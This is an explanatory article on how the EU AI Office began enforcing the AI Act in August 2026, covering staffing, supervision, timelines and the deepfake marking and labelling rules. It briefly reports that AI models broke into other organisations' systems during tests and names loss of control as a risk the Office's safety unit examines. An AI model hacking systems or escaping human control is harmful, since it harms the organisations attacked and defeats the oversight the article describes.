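# The EU's AI enforcement team in Brussels and how it polices deepfakes, sexual imagery and hacking

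## What the EU announced on 31 July 2026

On Friday 31 July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive in Brussels, announced that enforcement of the AI Act would begin that Sunday, 2 August. The Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies in all 27 member countries and to foreign companies that offer AI there. The Commission shares enforcement with authorities in each country and does its part through its AI Office.

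The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office would soon be able to enforce the Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. New transparency rules would also take effect. Companies would have to make sure that chatbot users know they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes (images, video or audio that AI has produced or altered and that would falsely appear authentic) would have to carry a label. The Commission published the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on meeting the transparency rules, opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and introduced a new scientific adviser. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge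 of "tech sovereignty", called the start of enforcement "an important step towards AI that people and businesses can understand and trust".

The same day, in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), Sam McNeil of the Associated Press (AP) reported that the EU had "rolled out a new team" to rein in AI companies across the world. McNeil wrote that Brussels would track violations such as sexually explicit material, fake photos and videos, and cyber threats to public infrastructure. Fortune ran the same text as McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), under a headline that put the team at "38 bureaucrats". Timing probably explains some of the emphasis on hacking, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. McNeil linked the rollout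 to those disclosures.

### The news story against the record

The Commission's press release did not mention a new team. The AI Office dates from a Commission decision of 24 January 2024, which the Act cites in its definition of the Office (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Early plans gave the Office 140 employees, 60 of whom already worked at the Commission, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published three days before the announcement, put the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36.

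Further down, the AP story reports a less dramatic fact, that the Commission was adding 38 people to the existing Office. The Cypriot outlet Politis treated the recruitment and the start of enforcement as separate items in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Chinese state agency Xinhua's report of the same announcement, does not mention a team. The Brussels news service Agence Europe wrote in *Implementation of European artificial intelligence legislation and new transparency requirements* that the Commission had "recalled" the start date, which is about right, since 2 August 2026 had been in the Act from the beginning.

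McNeil also wrote that the AI Act "comes into force on Sunday", but by then it had been in force for two years. An EU law becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force, but its provisions may apply only from later dates, and people don't have to follow them until then. Under Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after its publication. The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published it on 12 July 2024, so it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The opening recital of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same date.

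This is an easy mistake to make. The European Commission's own *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts "Entry into force" beside 1 August 2024, but says beside 2 August 2026 that the majority of the rules "come into force". Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* made the same mistake with 2 August 2025, a year before AP did. By August 2026, some of the bans had applied for eighteen months and the duties on model makers for a year, but anyone who takes the error at face value will conclude that AI companies had no duties under the Act until then.

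AP is harder to fault on its choice of subjects, because deepfakes, sexual imagery and hacking all appear in the press release, though for different reasons. Deepfakes come first, as part of the transparency rules. Hacking appears as "cyber offence", one of the large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models must address, along with chemical and nuclear incidents and loss of control. Sexual imagery comes near the end, under "Next steps", as the subject of a ban that starts on 2 December 2026. The AI Office therefore could not enforce that ban on 2 August, and the AP story gave no indication of this.

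### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, which helps explain why the dates differ. When the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, it meant to regulate only applications of AI, but after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, lawmakers decided to cover the underlying technology as well (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

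A model is the trained engine inside a system, which is the product people use. The Act defines a system as machine-based, operating with some degree of autonomy and inferring from its input how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. The European Commission explains in its guidance that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which makes the whole thing a system. The same company may well make both the model and the system. But if a start-up builds an image app on somebody else's model, the start-up is responsible for the system and the model's maker remains responsible for the model.

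The Act also divides people and companies by what they do. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as an advertising agency does when it makes a campaign with an image generator. Private, non-professional use does not make someone a deployer, so the Act's labelling duty does not apply to a person who fakes a video of a neighbour for fun, though other laws may.

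The Act covers providers in the United States or China that put their products on the EU market. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when their system's output is used in the EU. It exempts AI used for military, defence and national security purposes and AI that exists solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems have a broad exemption, but they lose it if they fall under the bans or the transparency rules. That limit matters for deepfakes and sexual imagery, two of AP's three subjects, because a person who gives away a tool for making sexual deepfakes cannot rely on the open-source exemption.

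The Act's requirements depend on the type of AI product and its use. It bans some uses, legally termed prohibited practices. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline* gives the examples of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and profiling to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime. The Act allows high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education or border control, under strict conditions. The main duty for chatbots and generators of synthetic content is disclosure. Makers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model is capable enough to be classed as having systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce the large-scale harm it might cause.

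### Binding in 2025, enforceable in 2026

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the law deliberately gave the Commission no power to punish breaches for the first year. Article 113 brings forward the chapter on general-purpose models to August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines for model providers. It does not bring forward the chapter containing the Commission's powers to investigate those providers, so that chapter fell under the general date of 2 August 2026. National regulators could not enforce the duties in the meantime because the AI Office has sole authority over the model rules, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in March.

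The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that in the year before its enforcement powers began, providers already had to comply, and the AI Office received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", working-level talks about how a company assesses and reduces risk. Those talks remain the Office's first choice. "So, in one important way, nothing changes in August", the officials write. That may be so, but companies have different reasons to cooperate once the Commission can compel them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, order measures to reduce risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover,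 whichever is higher.

For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, the model rules apply only from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission. On the first day of enforcement, the Office could therefore use its new powers only on models less than a year old. This delay matters less than it may seem, because the leading companies replace their models often. The bans, however, cover every AI system, whatever its launch date.

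### A late rewrite of the timetable

The timetable that the Commission presented on 31 July was one week old. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amendments to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI (AI Omnibus), mainly to delay the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

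Talks between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, failed on 29 April 2026. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May after nine more hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they had disagreed over how the Act should treat AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the negotiators' deadline.

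The final text differs from the Commission's proposal in ways that bear directly on the announcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces where each change came from:

- The ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material was absent from the Commission's proposal. The Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026.
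- For high-risk systems, the Commission wanted a flexible start that depended on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.
- Providers of content generators already on the market got extra time to build in machine-readable marks. The Commission and Council had wanted to give them until February 2027 and Parliament until November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026.

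AI Law Wiki calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation. That is fair for high-risk systems, but the same law also created two new bans and put more AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, so it made the Act stricter on the matters in AP's headline. The law has also caused some confusion. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* says the new bans "have been postponed" to December, although they had no earlier start date.

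With the amendments in place, the Act's main dates are these:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for marking |
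| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in recruitment or education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The rules on AP's three subjects fall at different points on this calendar. The Act generally allows deepfakes as long as people can tell what they are. Providers must build machine-readable marks into their systems' output, and deployers must add a notice that people can see or hear. The European Commission had spelled out these duties eleven days before the announcement in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). For sexual imagery, the Act bans the systems themselves under certain conditions, along with their use for that purpose, and labelling the output does not lift the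 ban. The Act does not create a hacking offence, but it requires the makers of the most capable models to keep the risk of cyberattacks under control, and the AI Office checks whether they do.

| Subject | Kind of rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Disclosure, by providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| Sexual imagery | Ban on certain AI systems and on their use for this purpose | 2 December 2026 |
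| Hacking | Risk management, by providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for older models |

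## The enforcers and whom they supervise

The AI Office has no separate team for deepfakes, sexual imagery or hacking. Two of its units do most of the enforcement of the AI Act. Existing staff took up the new powers on 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the EU's budget for 2027. A day later, McNeil wrote that the 38 extra people "will begin monitoring AI companies", which sounds as if they were about to start.

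### How many people there are

Published staff counts range from 35 to 145, mostly because they cover different groups. A Commission official told Soares that the whole Office had 145 people in six teams, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The proposed expansion is also 38 people, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

The Cyprus News Agency, in a report carried by Politis, counted 71 people in the two units, while Soares's figures add up to 72. The agency expected about 40 more contract posts across both units during 2027, presumably rounding up the 38 proposed posts.

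The lowest figures seem to cover the safety unit alone. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, as Stan did. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier put the unit at "over 40" in a written answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that the New York Times still counted about 40 in late September. These differences are small enough to ignore. Roughly 40 people watch the most advanced models, roughly 70 work in the two enforcement units, and the other half of the Office does other work.

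The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the units in that other half as Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. Their names and the Office's list of tasks suggest that their job is mostly to get Europeans to develop and use AI. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, so the same commissioner is responsible for both promoting and policing AI.

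### Where the new posts stand

The planned expansion was once larger. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted 53 more people. They would handle the supervision that the AI Omnibus would move to Brussels and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision. By July 2026 the planned increase was 38. Some of the 53 may have joined by then, or the Commission may have meant to move them from other departments. If neither happened, the plan shrank by more than a quarter while the law was adding to the Office's work.

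The Commission advertised for staff before it had the budget. It sought about 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and legal officers, and applications closed on 8 September, according to Nair of the news site Forkast. In a recital to the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU had instead called for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. Recitals explain a law but aren't binding. The binding text, a new paragraph in Article 64, requires only "adequate resources" and makes even those subject to the budget procedure.

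The published positions in that procedure don't single out the Office. In September, the member governments proposed to freeze most support spending outside salaries and to take €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for AI projects among other things, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026). They left the Commission's own administrative budget almost unchanged, but noted with approval that it kept staffing levels stable, which doesn't clearly signal support for adding 38 people. Parliament's budget committee then voted to reverse all the Council's cuts, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The European Union’s budget for 2027* (2026).

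The two sides reached a deal on 11 November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). Parliament adopted it later that month by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions, The Brussels Times reported in *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). Negotiators won an extra €300 million for priorities such as research, transport and border management. These totals are too large to show whether the AI Office's 38 posts survived. In early December 2026, the EU had a budget for 2027 and applications had closed, but the posts were due only during 2027.

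### What the two units and their advisers do

The regulation and compliance unit works on what the Act requires and whether companies follow it. The AI safety unit examines how the makers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, where a model acts in ways that people cannot steer or stop. The tasks the Commission lists for the Office as a whole can be roughly grouped into legal and technical work. The legal work includes writing guidelines and helping 27 countries apply the Act in the same way. The technical work includes developing tests and benchmarks for models and helping decide which ones have systemic risk.

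Investigating a model would require both kinds of staff, because the Commission has to establish what the model can do and which duty its maker neglected. Of AP's three subjects, hacking clearly belongs to the safety unit. Deepfakes and sexual imagery presumably fall mainly to the compliance unit, since the rules on them concern finished products more than the underlying model's abilities.

The European Commission has appointed 60 outside experts to a Scientific Panel for renewable 24-month terms. They advise the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, and they also help national authorities, which may have to pay for the service. Most are academics, and the rest come from research organisations, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, but members don't have to be EU citizens. Members include Yoshua Bengio,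 the Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The panel chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

The panel can also act on its own initiative. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, Article 90 of the Act lets it send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, though it doesn't have to. An alert could be valuable because several members study dangerous abilities in models professionally and may notice a problem before the Office does. But members serve part-time and see a company's confidential material only if somebody gives it to them.

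The new Lead Scientific Advisor, Alessandro Abate, is a professor at the University of Oxford. The Commission describes the Office as having six units, plus the Lead Scientific Advisor and an adviser on international affairs. Abate is also on the Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November. Only the Commission, not the adviser or the panel, can open a case or fine a company.

### Is the Office too small?

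On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament who helped write the law, from different political groups, warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping up with "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, had argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Eight think tanks asked for a more gradual increase, from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A team of 36 can only enforce selectively, mainly when somebody complains, according to the same article.

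Touzet accepted the small numbers for now and told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that make the most capable models. This seems sensible, but the Office would have to choose which rules to leave largely unmonitored.

In the answer to Müller, Virkkunen defended the Office mainly by pointing to its expertise. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs. Virkkunen added that from August companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to a model. This is a fair point, because the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and hiring more engineers would not have solved that problem. But Virkkunen did not say how many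 investigations 40 people can run at once, which is what the critics wanted to know.

The AI Office is often compared with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Transformer reported in 2025, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that the institute had started with £100 million while the AI Office had €46.5 million. At least two people had left the Office for the institute that year. These figures are more than a year old, and one is a starting budget, so they don't measure the gap in late 2026. The institute researches and tests models but cannot fine anyone, so unlike the Office, it doesn't have to build cases that stand up in court. If anything, this difference makes the comparison worse for Brussels, because the Office had more to do and less money.

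The charge is probably stronger for AI systems than for models. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and 40 specialists can plausibly keep up with them if the companies have to hand over the evidence. But the AI Omnibus also put the Office in charge of many chatbots and image generators, and the compliance unit had 34 people for these and for much of the legal work. When the Office supervises systems, the law lets it appoint outside experts and auditors, and borrow investigators from national authorities if those authorities agree. It can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible.

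### Who supervises what

Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus changed who supervises AI systems. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system that runs on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another company in the same group (an "undertaking" in the law). The earlier text required the same provider for both, so a company might have avoided the Office's supervision by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot.

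The Office also supervises every AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who built the model. The Commission has designated these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month.

National authorities supervise the remaining systems, except those that EU institutions, bodies and agencies put on the market, put into service or use. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, is responsible for those.

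Some systems stay with national authorities even if one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water and electricity
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, as far as the Act already assigns them to a specialised supervisor
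- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

Most of these areas already have supervisors who know the field, and the lawmakers did not want the AI Office to displace them. In the legal text, the exceptions limit only the rule on company groups, so a very large platform cannot use one to remove its AI tools from the Office's supervision. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary by a civil-society project, lists the exceptions after describing both areas the Office supervises, as if they limited both.

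The exception for police and border authorities covers only systems that these bodies provide themselves. Few police forces train a general-purpose model and build their own product on it. If they buy a product from a company that made both the model and the product, this exception does not apply, although another might.

The AI Office supervises the providers of the systems assigned to it. It supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. National authorities supervise everyone else who uses these systems for work. A single deepfake can therefore fall under two regulators, the AI Office for the provider's mark and a national authority for the deployer's label.

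If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request to look into it. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it won't. That is a long wait for someone whose fake nude picture is already going round a school, although the Office may act sooner and other laws may offer faster help.

### Four cases

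Suppose an advertising agency in Lyon uses ChatGPT to make a lifelike picture of a footballer who never posed for it. OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model, so the AI Office checks whether the picture carries a machine-readable mark. The agency has to label the picture when it publishes the advertisement, and the French authorities check that it does. If a fan makes the same picture privately, only OpenAI's duty to mark it remains. By October 2026, as Uuk noted, the Commission had also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which gives the AI Office a second ground for supervising it.

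The result changes if the agency uses an app from a small firm in Tallinn that pays an American company for access to its model. The Estonian firm is the provider of the system, and a national authority checks whether its pictures carry the mark. The AI Office supervises only the underlying model. If the firm thinks the model is the problem, it can contact the Office through a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Many "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, are probably built the same way. National authorities, not the AI Office, would have been responsible for those apps when the ban on them began in December.

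If the agency instead uses an image generator inside a social network that counts as a very large platform, the AI Office supervises the generator's provider, even if the network rents the model from somebody else. Officials are supposed to look first at the risk assessments and audits that the platform must already produce under the Digital Services Act. They may use information gathered under that law to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees, which gives the company some control over how well the Commission's two enforcement teams can cooperate. If an outside firm provides the generator and the platform only uses it, the platform is a deployer outside the provider's corporate group, so it answers to a national authority under the AI Act, although the Commission supervises it under the Digital Services Act.

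If an EU agency runs a chatbot to answer questions from the public, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the chatbot, whether the agency built it or bought it. If the chatbot runs on a commercial model, the AI Office still supervises the model's maker but cannot investigate the agency.

### Companies in the United States and China

McNeil named OpenAI and DeepSeek, neither of them European, among the companies the Office would monitor. The Next Web pointed out that the Act will apply overwhelmingly to foreign companies, because Europe has few makers of advanced models apart from France's Mistral.

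The EU's power over foreign AI companies comes from its market. Before a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou can offer a model in the EU, Article 54 of the Act requires it to appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation available and cooperates with the AI Office. Makers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so a company can't limit it by selling little in Europe.

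Distance still makes enforcement harder. When the Office investigates an AI system, it can request documents and inspect the system remotely, but its officials may enter business premises only in the EU. This is a minor obstacle with a company like Google, which has thousands of employees in Dublin. A company with no staff or assets in Europe could ignore the Office's requests and refuse to pay fines, and the Commission would then have to rely on barring its product from the EU market.

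Even that would work poorly against open-weight models, whose makers publish the model files for anyone to download. The Next Web gave the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026. The Commission could order such a model off the EU market, but copies already on European computers would keep running. The Office therefore has the most leverage over companies that run their models on their own servers and earn money from European customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

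### The national authorities

The law makes enforcement of its rules on deepfakes and sexual imagery depend heavily on authorities outside Brussels. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that every EU country must designate at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before those systems go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. It also acts as the country's single point of contact.

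Governments had until 2 August 2025 to do this. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission listed contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries. More have probably followed since. On 18 November, the AI Board, on which every country has a representative, met in Brussels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that members exchanged experience of market surveillance and the bans. At least some authorities had therefore begun to work on them.

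It is harder to tell how many of the national authorities have enough money. The Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate funds and staff but sets no amount, and a contact point on the Commission's list may be a well-staffed regulator or a single official. In a country without a working authority, companies still have to obey the Act, but nobody there can fine an advertising agency under it for an unlabelled deepfake, or a start-up for selling a nudification app. The AI Office cannot take over such cases unless the company belongs to one of the groups it supervises. The Commission can press the government to act and eventually take it to the EU's Court of Justice, but this process usually lasts years.

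## Deepfakes: the duties to mark and label AI content

The AI Act allows deepfakes but bans AI systems that make sexual ones without consent. Its disclosure rules, in Article 50, require transparency about AI but don't restrict its use, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) told its clients. A label is no defence if a deepfake is a misleading advertisement or infringes copyright.

Businesses that use AI are responsible for visibly labelling content that looks authentic but isn't. The makers of AI systems add machine-readable marks for anyone who wants to check a file later. Two days before the rules began, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies that make or use AI would soon have to label such content, which is roughly right but doesn't separate the two duties.

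| Duty | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other interactive systems | Provider | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking | Provider | Mark synthetic images, video, audio and text, and offer a way to detect the marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| Labelling deepfakes | Deployer | Tell the audience that AI made or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |
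| Labelling text on matters of public interest | Deployer | Do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

Article 50 also covers systems that read people's emotions or sort them by biometric features, but that duty has little to do with deepfakes.

Companies had little time to prepare. The Commission published its guidelines less than two weeks before the duties began, and the code of practice on marking and labelling had been ready for only about six weeks by then, Reed Smith noted. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will presumably follow them until the court rules.

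### Telling people they are talking to a machine

A chatbot's provider must build the notice into the product so that users see or hear it by their first exchange. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also reject a general remark that a website uses AI, and the word "assistant" on its own, which could also describe a person. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users may become attached to the system or where a misunderstanding could hurt them, for example with AI companions or health advice. Providers must also design chatbots to disclose that they are AI when someone asks whether they are human.

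The duty to disclose is harder to apply to AI agents, because their developers often can't know whom an agent will contact. An agent that books restaurant tables may reach a waiter or another computer. The Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, and to name the person it is acting for.

Providers don't need a notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly and wants "almost no doubt" to remain. The exception covers coding tools that only professional developers can use and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. It doesn't cover a lifelike robot pet or a helpdesk chatbot whose replies customers might mistake for a person's. Providers whose chatbots are open to the general public, including children, can hardly rely on the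 exception, and a notice is so easy to add that few should want to.

### How marking works

The marking duty covers far more than deepfakes. An AI-generated picture of a dragon needs no label because it wouldn't deceive anyone, but the company whose generator produced it still has to mark it. Source code and very short outputs, such as image captions, need no mark. Neither do the results of ordinary editing, which the Commission takes to include correcting grammar, translating a text or removing red eyes from a photograph. Erasing a person from a photograph goes beyond ordinary editing if it changes the picture's meaning.

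The Act requires marks and detectors to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out how to meet these four requirements. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Code, no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content, so signatories put two layers of marking on images, video, audio and documents such as PDFs.

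The first layer is signed metadata, a note inside the file which records that AI made or altered the content. The generator computes a short digital summary of the content and the note, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate, and the check fails if somebody has since changed the content or the note. The Code doesn't name a product, but according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, only C2PA fits the description. C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. Signed metadata is precise and easy to read, but it is stored next to the picture in the file, so it can get lost when a website converts the file to another format.

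The second layer is a watermark, which is part of the content itself. The generator makes changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice, but a detector designed for the pattern can find them. A watermark is therefore more likely than metadata to survive copying. However, each watermarking technique generally needs its own detector, so a person checking a picture has to know or guess which company's generator produced it.

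Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it can only be marked with a watermark. In one common statistical method, the software divides its vocabulary into two halves according to a secret rule before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), then slightly favours one half. A human writer would pick from the favoured half about 50 percent of the time. If the software does so 60 percent of the time, a text of 200 tokens will contain about 120 favoured tokens instead of 100. About one human text in 350 would contain at least that many by chance. With 1,000 tokens, the count is about 600 instead of 500, and the probability of this happening by chance is below one in a billion.

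This is why the Code exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens and accepts lower reliability for slightly longer ones. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, including fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions. That seems wise, because an error rate of one in 350 would mean several false accusations a year at a large school. Some people feared that favouring certain words would make AI writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected this concern after Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text.

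Providers may also keep records of what their systems produce. Logging stores the output word for word, which suits text. Fingerprinting stores a condensed description of a picture or recording, so the provider can recognise it even after small changes. Both methods are optional, and neither is enough without the other layers. They also create a privacy problem because the provider holds an archive of what its customers made, so the Code gives users control over what a provider logs and how long it keeps the data.

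### Detectors and the missing pass mark

The Act also requires providers to make their output detectable, since a mark is useless if nobody can read it. Signatories of the Code must offer a free detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but never fact-checkers, the media or independent researchers. The provider must delete an uploaded file as soon as the check is over. Users can ask for a signed and dated copy of the result, which a newspaper could keep in case somebody disputes its story.

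According to IPTC, a fact-checker who wants to test a suspicious picture currently has to upload it to one company's detector after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier. They can agree on a standard way to send a query to the right detector, add a public tag to each file naming the right detector, or run a joint detector.

Signatories to the Code must test whether their marks survive compression, cropping and screenshots, as well as printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen. They must also look for forged marks, because a politician could dismiss a genuine recording if a detector wrongly attributed it to AI. The Code asks for "low error rates" but doesn't define a passing rate, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two companies could therefore both report success even if one's detector misses far more than the other's,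 and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their results, though some may do so. Signatories give their compliance documents to the authorities on request. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, had asked for stronger rules on public reporting in its April comments on the Code's second draft. It also wanted better privacy protection, a more reliable record of each file's history, and stricter requirements for open-weight models.

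The final Code encourages companies to add detailed metadata but to leave out privacy-sensitive information, and the Commission's final guidelines don't require a full history of each file. An open-source image generator has to mark its output like any other, but this duty applies only to finished systems. Someone who publishes just the underlying model is encouraged, but not required, to build marking into it. This is probably the largest technical gap in the scheme, because people can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where no company adds a mark to the output.

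Forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked content, could in theory fill the gap. In June 2026 the Code treated them as not mature enough and made them optional.

### What counts as a deepfake

Deployers are responsible for labelling, which is required only for deepfakes and certain texts. To count as a deepfake, content must both look authentic and resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The deployer doesn't need to have intended to deceive anyone. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on a good year is a deepfake, even if the executive approved every word.

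The Commission reads the word "existing" very broadly. It counts any person or event that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic portrait of an invented person can be a deepfake. The guidelines justify this by the purpose of the rule, since an invented witness can mislead people as effectively as a copy of a real one. The policy is sensible, but it is not the most natural reading of the text, and a company facing a fine over an invented face would have a decent argument in court. The definition excludes things that defy nature, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice arguing about cheese.

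The definition will affect advertisers most. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label if it doesn't mislead people about the car. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is does need a label, but labelling it doesn't exempt the advertisement from consumer law.

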